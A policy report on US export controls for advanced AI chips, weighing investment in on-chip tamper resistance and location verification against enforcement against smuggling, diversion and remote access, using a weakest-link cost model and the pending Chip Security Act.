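# Dividing effort between AI chip tamper resistance and export-control enforcement

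## AI chip controls, tamper resistance and the routes around them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China and dozens of other countries. A government can make such restrictions harder to evade by having tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips to report or limit their use. It can also strengthen enforcement so that chips are harder to smuggle, pass on or rent abroad. Both approaches take money and skilled staff, and the effectiveness of each depends partly on how a determined buyer responds.

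AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. These operations are most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia, the American market leader, derives its accelerators from graphics processors (GPUs), and the industry uses "accelerator" and "GPU" almost interchangeably. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of accelerators, and in some cases more than 100,000, to train a single system.

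### Export controls and the role of BIS

Governments can control AI through chips more easily than through data or algorithms, because a chip is a physical object that only one buyer can have at a time, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. A few firms, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, design the chips, fabricate them and build the machines that fabricate them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them leave almost all other chips unaffected.

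The United States controls AI chip exports partly for military reasons and partly to stay ahead in technology. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), begins with a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists cyberattacks, biological weapons design and mass surveillance among the uses that worry policymakers.

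The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It issued its first AI chip controls on October 7, 2022, and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An exporter needs a BIS license to ship chips above a set performance level to a listed country, and BIS can refuse the license or attach conditions. This requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with American components, tools or software, including those made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most advanced chips. End-use rules also prohibit sellers from supplying chips that they know will go to a forbidden user or purpose. Exporters check their buyers against the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of organizations. BIS also sends officers abroad to check whether goods are at the location given in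 the export paperwork. Violators face fines and the loss of export privileges, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

Most export-control enforcement happens at the point of sale. The think tank CNAS points out that neither exporters nor Commerce officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. In one case it describes, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center where inspectors could see them, and then shipped them to China.

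### What a governed chip would do

Proposals for governed chips aim to close that gap. A governed chip is an AI chip with a built-in mechanism that reports or limits where the chip runs, who runs it or what it does. Location verification and license locks are the mechanisms that matter most for export controls.

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. An inspector can do this by visiting a data center and counting the chips. A more ambitious method uses signal timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its response with a unique secret key, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × t kilometers away. A 10-millisecond round trip, for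 example, means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and Internet routes are indirect, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit. Repeating the test with several servers gives a circle around each one, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

An owner can delay a chip's replies, but this only widens the circles within which the chip could be. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in forbidden territory whenever a measurement fails to rule that out. The weak point is the chip's secret key. If an owner could extract it, another device could respond in the chip's place, so timing checks don't work without some protection against tampering. Cost is less of an obstacle. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of under $1 million over several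 years to set up and maintain a system with several dozen servers.

A license lock limits what a chip can do without a valid license, which here means a signed digital file, not the export license that BIS grants. The file authorizes a set amount of work, which a meter on the chip counts, for example in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new file. One design from RAND, an American research organization, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. Each file names the chip it is valid for and carries a running number, so an owner cannot use it on another chip or use it twice. A smuggled chip would work until its allowance ran out, and the issuer could then decline to renew it. Intel already sells a similar product, On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they own.

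Someone still has to act on the result of a location check, whereas a lock takes effect without an investigator.

### Tamper resistance, tamper evidence and tamper response

A restricted buyer who gets hold of a governed chip has a motive to disable the mechanism and can keep trying for as long as the chip is useful. Tamper resistance is how much money, skill and time it takes to succeed. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-resistant" if some, but not all, relevant attackers lack the resources to defeat it, and "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker could defeat it.

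Tamper evidence leaves traces of an attack that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but it does not stop the attack. One example is packaging that nobody can open and reseal without leaving a mark. With tamper response, hardware that detects an intrusion reacts to it, for instance by erasing the keys the chip needs to start or by permanently disabling the chip. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys in this way. Doing the same for accelerators is harder because the enclosure has to let hundreds of watts of heat escape and because false alarms add up across many chips. If each chip raised one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day.

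The tamper resistance a chip needs depends on who is attacking it. Ansari distinguishes three groups: commercial firms, which would mostly look for flaws in software and license checks; well-funded groups capable of selective physical attacks; and states with semiconductor laboratories. A state can probably defeat any single chip, but repeating the laboratory work on thousands of chips is economically implausible. The greater danger from a state is a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture. Ansari concludes that mechanisms should be more expensive for the first two groups to defeat than to obey, and should leave evidence when a state attacks them, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations. This standard is sensible for a treaty between states but works less well against smuggling, because American inspectors are unlikely ever to examine a chip that has already reached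 a Chinese data center, and an owner who doesn't mind discovery loses nothing by leaving evidence of tampering.

### Six routes to ungoverned compute

Ungoverned compute is computing power that a restricted buyer can use without limits from built-in mechanisms or export rules. A route is one way of getting it.

- Tampering with a governed chip: the buyer defeats the mechanism or falsifies what it reports. The buyer must first obtain the chip, so tampering often comes on top of another route.
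- Smuggling: middlemen move chips across a border under a false buyer, destination or description. CSIS refers to investigative reports of bulk orders above $100 million, which included whole servers as well as chips.
- Diversion by a lawful buyer: a company that imported chips legally passes them on to a buyer or use that the export rules forbid. The original export may have been entirely in order, so a check of the papers at that point finds nothing.
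- Remote access: the buyer uses chips in another country's data center over a network, without owning them. No hardware crosses the restricted border, although a BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes, now requires a license for chips that will supply significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies.
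- Licensed purchase of weaker chips: a chipmaker sells a model that falls below the control threshold, or one for which BIS will grant a license. Nvidia designed the H800 and A800 to stay under the 2022 limit on the speed of links between chips, and BIS added both to the controlled list in 2023.
- Chips made at home: the restricted country designs and fabricates its own. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls had aimed to hold such factories at 14 to 16 nanometers.

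These routes overlap. The Malaysian case looked on paper like a lawful sale followed by diversion, but it was in substance smuggling from the start. Licensed purchase fits the definition of ungoverned compute least well, because licenses come with conditions. It still belongs on the list because a chip bought under license does much of the computing for which the buyer might otherwise have turned to a smuggler.

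### Route cost

Route cost is what a route costs above the lawful price for one chip's worth of compute, including expected losses from being caught. As a sum:

route cost = price premium + middlemen's fees + cost of delay + cost of lost performance + (chance of detection × loss on detection)

In this example, which uses invented figures, a chip has a lawful price of $40,000. The buyer pays a premium of $8,000 and middlemen's fees of $3,000. The chip arrives three months late out of a useful life of four years, which wastes a sixteenth of its value, or $2,500. Without the maker's support, it performs 10% worse than it should, which costs another $4,000. There is a 5% chance of losing $60,000 in seized goods and penalties, an expected loss of $3,000. The route cost is therefore $20,500. Doubling the chance of detection would add $3,000, the same as doubling the middlemen's fees.

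In a real market, these parts overlap. Smugglers charge more because they risk prison, so the price already includes some of that risk, and an analyst who adds it again as an expected loss counts it twice. The relative size of the parts also differs by route. Lost performance is probably the largest part for weaker and domestically made chips, while a customer renting computing power in a foreign data center has to allow for the chance that the operator cuts off service.

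Tampering adds two further costs. The first is finding a weakness, a one-time expense that the buyer can spread over every chip that shares it. An effort of $50 million costs $1,000 a chip over 50,000 chips and $100,000 a chip over 500. A mechanism that shuts out a small buyer may therefore barely slow a large one, although size helps much less if every chip needs its own laboratory work. The second cost is breakage. If a tamper response destroys one chip in five, the buyer needs 1.25 chips for each one that works, which adds a quarter of the purchase price.

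Few measured costs are available, and they cover only parts of a smuggling route. CNAS estimates that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can need years to expose one and add it to the Entity List. Spread over 2,400 chips, the shell company adds only one or two dollars to the cost of each chip, though this leaves out the smuggler's other expenses.

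### What exists in December 2026

Export controls are already enforced, but governed AI chips mostly do not exist. Accelerators such as the H100 have some of the features such chips would need. They check at start-up that their internal software carries the maker's signature, and they can send a signed report of their state to an outside party. But Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share hardware, not to withstand an owner with physical access.

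| Measure | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licenses, end-use rules, Entity List, inspections, penalties | In force |
| License rule on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Licensed sales to China of some chips, such as Nvidia's H200 | Allowed case by case |
| Signed start-up software and signed status reports | Present on chips such as the H100 |
| Mandatory location verification | Proposal |
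| License locks on AI accelerators | Proposal, at the research stage |
| Tamper-responding enclosures for AI accelerators | Research |

The case-by-case sales follow from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and they were continuing in the first days of December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Location verification is the furthest along of the proposals. In April 2026, Ansari rated the software version as needing engineering but no basic research. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Locks built into the hardware are further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18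 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and four more years before enough chips in use would have them.

Hardly anyone needs to tamper with chips now, because a smuggled chip without a control mechanism works as well as a legal one. Tampering will become a serious way around the controls only as chips with these mechanisms replace the current stock. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without them will keep growing for as long as the mechanisms take to develop.

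A government with one more dollar to spend on AI chip controls has to decide where it should go, whether the dollar comes from its own budget or is a cost that its rules place on chipmakers. It could pay for engineers to make chip locks harder to defeat, investigators to trace shell companies, or officials to check what foreign data centers rent out and to whom. A buyer trying to get around the controls compares all six routes and can switch between them.

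## The case for hardening chips no further than the cheapest way round

A buyer who can choose among several routes to ungoverned compute will take the cheapest, so a government gains nothing by making the other routes more expensive while the cost of the cheapest stays the same. For governed chips, this implies that engineers should make tampering as expensive as the cheapest alternative, but no more expensive than that.

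### Weakest links in economics

The reasoning comes from the economics of public goods, things such as flood defenses that benefit everyone, whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists had usually treated the supply of a public good as the sum of individual contributions. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer studied cases that follow a weakest-link rule, in which the smallest contribution sets the supply. In his example, the inhabitants of a low-lying island each build a stretch of the dyke. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so if the stretches have heights x1 to xn, the island's protection is min(x1, ..., xn).

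An islander gains nothing by building a dike higher than the lowest neighbor's, but one who builds lower gets flooded along with everyone else. Hirshleifer concluded that people shirk less under this rule than when contributions add up. The result can still be poor, because if everyone has built low, nobody gains by building higher alone. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested the theory on volunteers. Their subjects behaved much as the theory predicts when they chose in turn, and partly as it predicts when they chose simultaneously.

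Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer security. The probability that a system works is P(F), where F combines the efforts x1 and x2 of two people in one of three ways:

- Total effort, F = x1 + x2: the strength of a city wall depends on the combined work of its builders.
- Weakest link, F = min(x1, x2): the wall varies in height, and its lowest point decides whether the city holds.
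- Best shot, F = max(x1, x2): the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

Each person values a working system at v and pays c for each unit of effort. In the weakest-link case, each matches the other's effort until a little more would cost them more than they would gain. The person with the lowest ratio of v to c therefore determines the system's reliability.

Varian also works out what a planner would do who cared about both people and could direct their efforts. The planner would make the two efforts equal, because anything above the minimum is waste, and would raise them together until

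(v1 + v2) × P′(x) = c1 + c2

Here P′(x) is the gain in reliability from a little more effort on both links. The right-hand side reflects the cost of an extra unit of protection, which is c1 + c2 because both links have to rise. Protection is therefore more expensive under the weakest-link rule than in the total-effort case, where the planner could buy it from whichever person had the lower cost.

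### One government and a buyer who chooses

Hirshleifer and Varian were mainly interested in free riding, where people leave the work to others. That problem largely disappears when a single government, like Varian's planner, decides how much protection each route gets. But the least protected route still sets the overall level of protection, because the buyer will choose the cheapest way round however the defenders divide the work.

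*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender of this kind, a security manager with one fixed budget for a whole company. Because a hacker can strike anywhere, the paper treats the company's defense as only as strong as that of its weakest target. Its model is complicated by the fact that a hacker's targets differ in value. The chip case is simpler because all routes around the controls lead to the same thing, a chip's worth of compute, so the buyer only has to compare costs.

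If there are n routes and c1 to cn are their route costs, the buyer pays

C = min(c1, ..., cn)

C, the cost of the cheapest route, rises when that route is made more expensive, but only until it costs as much as the next cheapest, at which point the buyer switches. Making any other route more expensive leaves C unchanged. If two routes tie for cheapest, C rises only if both become more expensive. A newly discovered route can lower C but never raise it.

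The figures in this example are invented. They are in thousands of dollars per chip and measure amounts above the lawful price. Renting compute abroad costs the buyer 3, smuggling in an ungoverned chip costs 6, tampering with a lawfully held governed chip costs 10, and using domestically made chips costs 12. The compute is worth 20 to the buyer.

| Route | At the start | Tampering raised to 30 | Renting raised to 8 |
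|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Smuggling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tampering | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Home-made chips | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Buyer pays | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Tripling the cost of tampering doesn't raise the buyer's costs, because the buyer is already renting. Raising the cost of renting from 3 to 8 adds only 3 to the buyer's costs, because the buyer would switch to smuggling, which costs 6. The other 2 would matter only if smuggling also became more expensive.

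Hardening the chip doesn't raise the buyer's cost in the example, because the buyer chooses the cheapest route and still pays 3. If buyers instead took the four routes at random, each equally often, raising the cost of tampering to 30 would lift their average cost from 7.75 to 12.75, and strengthening any of the routes would help a little. A government that judges its controls by the average strength of its measures would therefore mistakenly count the hardened chip as a large success.

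In this example, hardening chips helps only after the cost of renting has risen by 7 and the cost of smuggling by 4, because until then tampering is not among the cheapest routes. Raising the cost of all three by 2 from there brings the buyer's cost to 12, which is also the cost of home-made chips. So at most 2 of the 20 that the government added to the cost of tampering could be useful, unless home-made chips also became more expensive.

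### Two limits on useful hardening

Let t be the cost of tampering, r the cost of the cheapest other route, and V the most that the buyer would pay above the lawful price. The buyer tampers only if this is cheaper than every other route and worth the money, so t must be below both r and V. Once t has passed the lower of the two, further hardening changes neither what the buyer does nor what the buyer pays. The most that hardening can usefully achieve is therefore

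t = min(r, V)

In the example, r is 3 and V is 20, so the limit is 3. Tampering already costs 10, so the government could switch to a simpler, less secure mechanism without losing any protection. If it shut down renting and smuggling completely, r and the limit would both rise to 12. V becomes the limit only if every other route costs more than 20.

A buyer whose cost reaches r switches to another route and still gets the compute, while a buyer whose cost reaches V gives up. To prevent purchases, the government therefore has to raise the cost of every route to V. Until then it only makes purchases more expensive, which has some value because a buyer with a fixed budget gets fewer chips. At a lawful price of $40,000, $1 billion buys the equivalent of about 23,300 chips when the route adds $3,000 per chip and about 21,700 when it adds $6,000, a reduction of 6.5%.

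Higher costs also deter buyers who were barely interested. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a framework published by RAND, describes actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Export controls and cloud access rules raise that cost, which matters most to actors who value the capability at close to what it costs. Raising C from 3 to 6 would stop a buyer who valued the compute at 5, but not the buyer in the example, who values it at 20.

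Varian reaches a result similar to the value limit in a model with one attacker and one defender. If protection costs the defender less, relative to what is at stake, than attack costs the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. If attack costs less by that measure, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker keeps trying. Doing just enough is therefore safe only for a defender with the advantage, and a government facing a buyer who wants compute very badly may not have it.

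Hardening chips past the limit also costs money, because the manufacturer has to build the protection into every chip, including those that go to honest customers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use 5% of a chip's cost as an illustrative figure for security measures, rising to 10% if rival countries insist on duplicate safeguards. On a $40,000 chip, 5% is $2,000, or $2 billion for a million chips. If the cheapest way round is to rent for $3,000, that spending would not raise the restricted buyer's costs.

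### How close chip-policy authors come

The argument in this form applies security economics to AI chips. Chip-policy authors use parts of it, but they more often base the standard for tamper resistance on the value limit than on the cost of other routes.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives almost exactly the value limit for flexHEGs, a proposed design in which a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure checks what an AI chip is doing. By its standard, such a system is secure enough when getting around it costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. Ansari's standard, that tampering should cost commercial and non-state attackers more than obeying the rules, is equivalent for a buyer who cannot get a license, because obeying means going without the compute, which costs that buyer V.

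O'Gara and colleagues argue that protection against tampering may have to be unusually reliable, because evading the rules could bring large economic or military advantages. A high V raises the value limit but not the limit set by the cheapest way round, since a buyer with so much to gain will also pay for smuggling or renting if they are cheaper. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) ties the level of protection to the setting. Tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can occasionally visit, and stronger protection would make visits less necessary. This standard depends on who holds the chip and who can examine it, not on the price of compute from elsewhere.

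Aarne and Petrie come closest to the full argument. They treat tampering with governed chips and building up stocks of ungoverned ones as separate ways around an international agreement, and discuss defenses against both. They argue that even imperfect oversight of chip production would probably be enough to keep production from being "the weakest link", since an attacker would find it easier to compromise the chips another way. This is the rule for when to stop adding protection, but they apply it to different ways of compromising a governed chip, not to the choice between tampering and smuggling.

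Aarne and Petrie also discuss consumer graphics cards. If small amounts of compute turned out to be dangerous, governments might want to restrict new consumer chips. Aarne and Petrie expect this to do little to hamper malicious users, because recalling the cards already in circulation would be impractical. They conclude that the restrictions would probably not justify their administrative cost and the harm to trade. Old, uncontrolled chips would be the way around these restrictions, as cheap renting is in the worked example.

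CNAS draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. It reports that shell companies are cheap and that existing chip mechanisms need significant hardening against well-resourced attackers. Under the minimum formula, cheap shell companies are a reason to deal with smuggling before paying for harder chips. CNAS treats them as a reason to develop governed chips, because a location check could expose a smuggled chip and a license lock could disable it. Smuggling and tampering would then not be independent routes, although the formula assumes they are.

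### What the argument assumes

The minimum formula assumes that the routes are separate, so raising the cost of one doesn't change the cost of the others. They are separate in the worked example because the smuggled chips are ungoverned and the tamperer starts with a lawfully held chip. If the smuggled chips are governed, the buyer has to smuggle and then tamper, and the two costs add up along a single route, as in Varian's total-effort case.

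The argument also assumes that everyone knows the costs. A buyer who misjudges them may take an expensive route, and a government that misjudges them may strengthen the wrong one. The cost of tampering is especially hard to predict, because a single newly discovered flaw could cut it from 10 to almost nothing. Fielder and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the attacker to off-the-shelf tools and known weaknesses, which would be hard to justify for a state-backed buyer. A chip sold today will be in use for years, and its maker can do little to strengthen the hardware after the sale, so r should reflect the cost of other routes over the chip's life, not only at the time of design. Some hardening beyond today's limit may therefore be sensible insurance, though how much depends on how likely today's cost estimates are to prove wrong.

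The argument holds only if supply on each route is unlimited at a constant price. If foreign data centers could rent out only part of the computing power the buyer wants, the buyer would have to get the rest by a more expensive route, so more than one route would matter.

The formula also treats all buyers as the same, although they differ in their contacts, skills and size. Suppose a second buyer already holds governed chips but has no reliable middlemen, and foreign data centers turn it away. Its costs might be 14 for renting, 13 for smuggling, 10 for tampering and 12 for home-made chips. Tampering is its cheapest route. If hardening raises the cost of tampering to 30, the buyer will switch to home-made chips and pay 12 instead of 10. Hardening can therefore raise costs for some buyers even when it is wasted on others, so a government needs to know how much demand comes from each kind.

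Finally, the argument holds only if the government's aim is to keep compute away from the buyer. Aarne and Petrie point out that ungoverned chips undermine a system meant to uphold rules everywhere, but not one meant only to check what particular actors do with particular chips. A governed chip may also protect something that can't be obtained another way. If an AI company keeps a valuable model on such chips, a thief may need to break into only one of them to copy the model, and couldn't get it by buying cheap compute elsewhere.

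## The case for putting hardware security first

People who want security mechanisms built into AI chips early are thinking about later years, whereas the argument for limited hardening compares the costs of different routes at one moment. A government can hire investigators or raise penalties at any time, but nobody can add a security circuit to a chip that has already left the factory.

### Why advocates want mechanisms early

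One reason to put hardware security first is the number of chips. Millions of AI chips are in use, BIS has few officers to send abroad to inspect them, and an owner can move a chip the day after a visit. A security mechanism built into the chip moves with it. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS calls today's export controls "lackluster as a stand-alone solution" and warns that smuggling could grow significantly.

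Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of it (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he added that no company can stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

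CNAS also expects on-chip mechanisms to make export controls narrower. When officials can't tell who is using a chip, they have to restrict sales to whole countries, which loses American firms sales and encourages foreign buyers to look for other suppliers. If chips could shut out unauthorized users, BIS could allow more exports and concentrate on particular users and uses.

The most urgent part of the case concerns chips already sold. Suppose, using invented figures, that exporters ship 1, 2, 4 and 8 million chips in four successive years, and that each chip stays useful for four years. A rule that starts at the end of the fourth year leaves 15 million ungoverned chips in use. If the government waits one more year, that number rises to 30 million, because exporters ship another 16 million while only the oldest million wear out.

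But fast growth also means that new chips soon outnumber old ones. In the same example, governed chips make up 53% of the stock one year after the rule starts and 80% after two, whereas with constant sales they would make up 25% and 50%. A buyer who needs 50,000 chips of any age could still find them among the ungoverned ones for years, but a buyer who wants the newest model could not.

CNAS adds that a government could leave the mechanisms unused once they were in the chips, then respond quickly if a new danger appeared. This reasoning is strongest for parts that need their own circuits, such as protected storage for keys. It is weaker for location checks that run in software, because a maker can offer those as an update to some chips already in use. A smuggler, however, has little reason to install the update.

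### Hardening features that chips already have

Much of the technology is already in everyday products. CNAS cites the iPhone, which blocks the installation of unauthorized applications, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Some multiplayer games use a security device in the player's computer to detect cheating.

Most of these features protect an owner who wants them to work, but a restricted buyer wants them to fail. CNAS treats protection against such a buyer, who has physical access to the chip, as the main technical problem.

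It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would check that the chip was running valid, up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and, where necessary, that it had a current license. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating. When researchers found a flaw in the firmware, the maker could issue a correction, and owners would have to install it to keep using their chips. This partly addresses the worry that one discovery could make tampering cheap for years, although an update can't repair a flaw in the circuits.

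CNAS divides the settings in which chips might be used into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial, and suggests working up to the hardest in stages:

1. Makers use firmware updates to put an early form of license lock on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion.
2. They make chips tamper-evident.
3. They harden later generations further, with tamper-proof chips as the goal.

The government would pay outsiders to look for weaknesses, beginning with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current chips. The prize would also help show how much tampering costs.

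CNAS wants chipmakers to do most of the development. In return for building in specified features, they would get a commitment from the Commerce Department about future access to export markets, such as a promise not to extend controls to more countries. This would spare the public budget, but the government would give up some freedom to tighten its controls.

### An off-switch spread across the chip

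A single security module gives an attacker a single target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025), James Petrie proposes instead to scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as part of the addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
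2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licenses.
3. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip again.

The chip needs regular permission to keep running because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the Internet and in an unknown place. The main design also keeps no secret on the chip. The public key stored there can check a license but can't create one, so an attacker who reads it out gains nothing.

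The random numbers prevent an owner from using a license twice. Each is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10^25. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them, and repeat this on every chip. The attacker's work adds up across the blocks, much as efforts do in Varian's total-effort case, unless a single failure affects all the blocks at once, such as a shared design error, a broken method of encryption or the theft of the keys that sign licenses. Petrie would guard against this by giving different batches of chips different keys, requiring several parties to cooperate in signing, and mixing several block designs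 on one chip, including some that use no cryptography.

Petrie mainly imagines an opponent with about $1 billion, a secret project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget comes to $10,000 per chip for 100,000 chips and $100,000 per chip for 10,000, which is two and a half times the $40,000 lawful price used in the earlier examples. A lock that withstood such a project would be far stronger than a government needs as long as smuggling or renting costs a few thousand dollars per chip.

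The design exists only on paper, and its ability to withstand a billion-dollar opponent is an untested goal. A chipmaker would still have to fit the blocks into a commercial chip without slowing it, and auditors would have to confirm that every useful path through the chip passes through them. Someone would also have to run a service that issues licenses for thousands of blocks on each chip, and have skilled attackers test the finished product. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version that would run on existing security hardware. It could be ready sooner, but a sophisticated physical attack might defeat it by compromising a single point.

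### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is considering something much more modest. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which the bill defines so broadly that it need not be on the chip at all. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered the text as an amendment to the House version of the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga 2026) accepts four kinds of mechanism:

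- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips.
- Periodic certifications that every chip is accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must show that it has continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
- Ping-based location checks, in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip through secure software or firmware.
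- Any other mechanism that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion. The rules would cover only chips outside the United States that are designed or marketed for data centers.

| Deadline in the June text | What Commerce does |
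|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Proposes regulations |
| 1 year | Issues the final rule and requires a mechanism on exported chips |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Studies improvements, including ways to prevent tampering |
| Up to 2 years after completing a study | May require the improved mechanisms |

The bill's timetable has become slower since 2025, when Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, planned to give Commerce six months to write regulations. Its verification requirement has also become looser. The March 2026 version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only to the extent that Commerce recommends it.

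The final rule also may, but need not, require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted location, or when they find evidence of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Commerce would get firmer powers to verify where exported chips are and to record each one's location and user. CNAS considers some way of tracking ownership necessary to support any on-chip mechanism.

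The act includes a clause stating that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause does not forbid Commerce to require one. Commerce could also waive the act's requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

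The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were trying to add it and two other measures to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, and Beijing objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). One companion measure would block sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, a recent Nvidia generation, for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment.

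House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3, Faisal reports. Scott had not signaled support for the measures before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of December 4, Congress had not yet published the combined text, so its wording may differ from Huizenga's. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, which makes the bill a good way to pass measures that might stall alone.

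### How much hardening the act would buy

Nearly all the measures on the act's list help officials discover that a chip has gone missing, but few make the chip harder to tamper with. Audits and certifications don't change the chip. A ping-based check is only as trustworthy as the chip's existing protection for its secret key. Even the fourth category covers mechanisms that show a chip has not been diverted, so a lock that only disabled diverted chips might not qualify.

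The timetable also supports putting hardware security first. For the first rule, Commerce must choose techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, and the act does not direct it to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The act includes tamper prevention as a subject of the study due after two years. If the act became law in December 2026 and Commerce took all the time allowed, tougher requirements from the first study would arrive at the end of 2030. A chip sold just before then would still be in use in 2034. This order is nearly the reverse of what CNAS recommends, because the circuits that nobody can add to a chip later would come last.

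Still, the study would have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips on a large scale. A government needs that estimate to decide how much hardening is worthwhile, and Commerce would have it before requiring any.

A light mechanism may also be enough for some purposes. Under the act, a smuggled chip that stopped responding to location checks would keep running at full speed, so its final owner would have no need to tamper with it. The middleman has a reason to tamper, because he wants the chip to appear to be somewhere like Malaysia so that the seller keeps supplying more. Preventing false location reports therefore matters more under the act than preventing tampering in a laboratory in China.

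Audits can also be evaded. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, which gives an owner time to remove anything incriminating. The smuggler who showed inspectors 2,400 chips in Malaysia and shipped them to China afterward did not need advance warning. Surprise visits would help only if inspectors returned often enough to notice missing chips.

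### Feasibility

The chip industry's main objection is that nobody has shown location checks work at the necessary scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations want proof that the technology works when deployed globally before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, calls this a catch-22, since such proof requires the deployment that the associations oppose. It points to working prototypes on H100 chips and notes that chips already send data on their temperature and power use.

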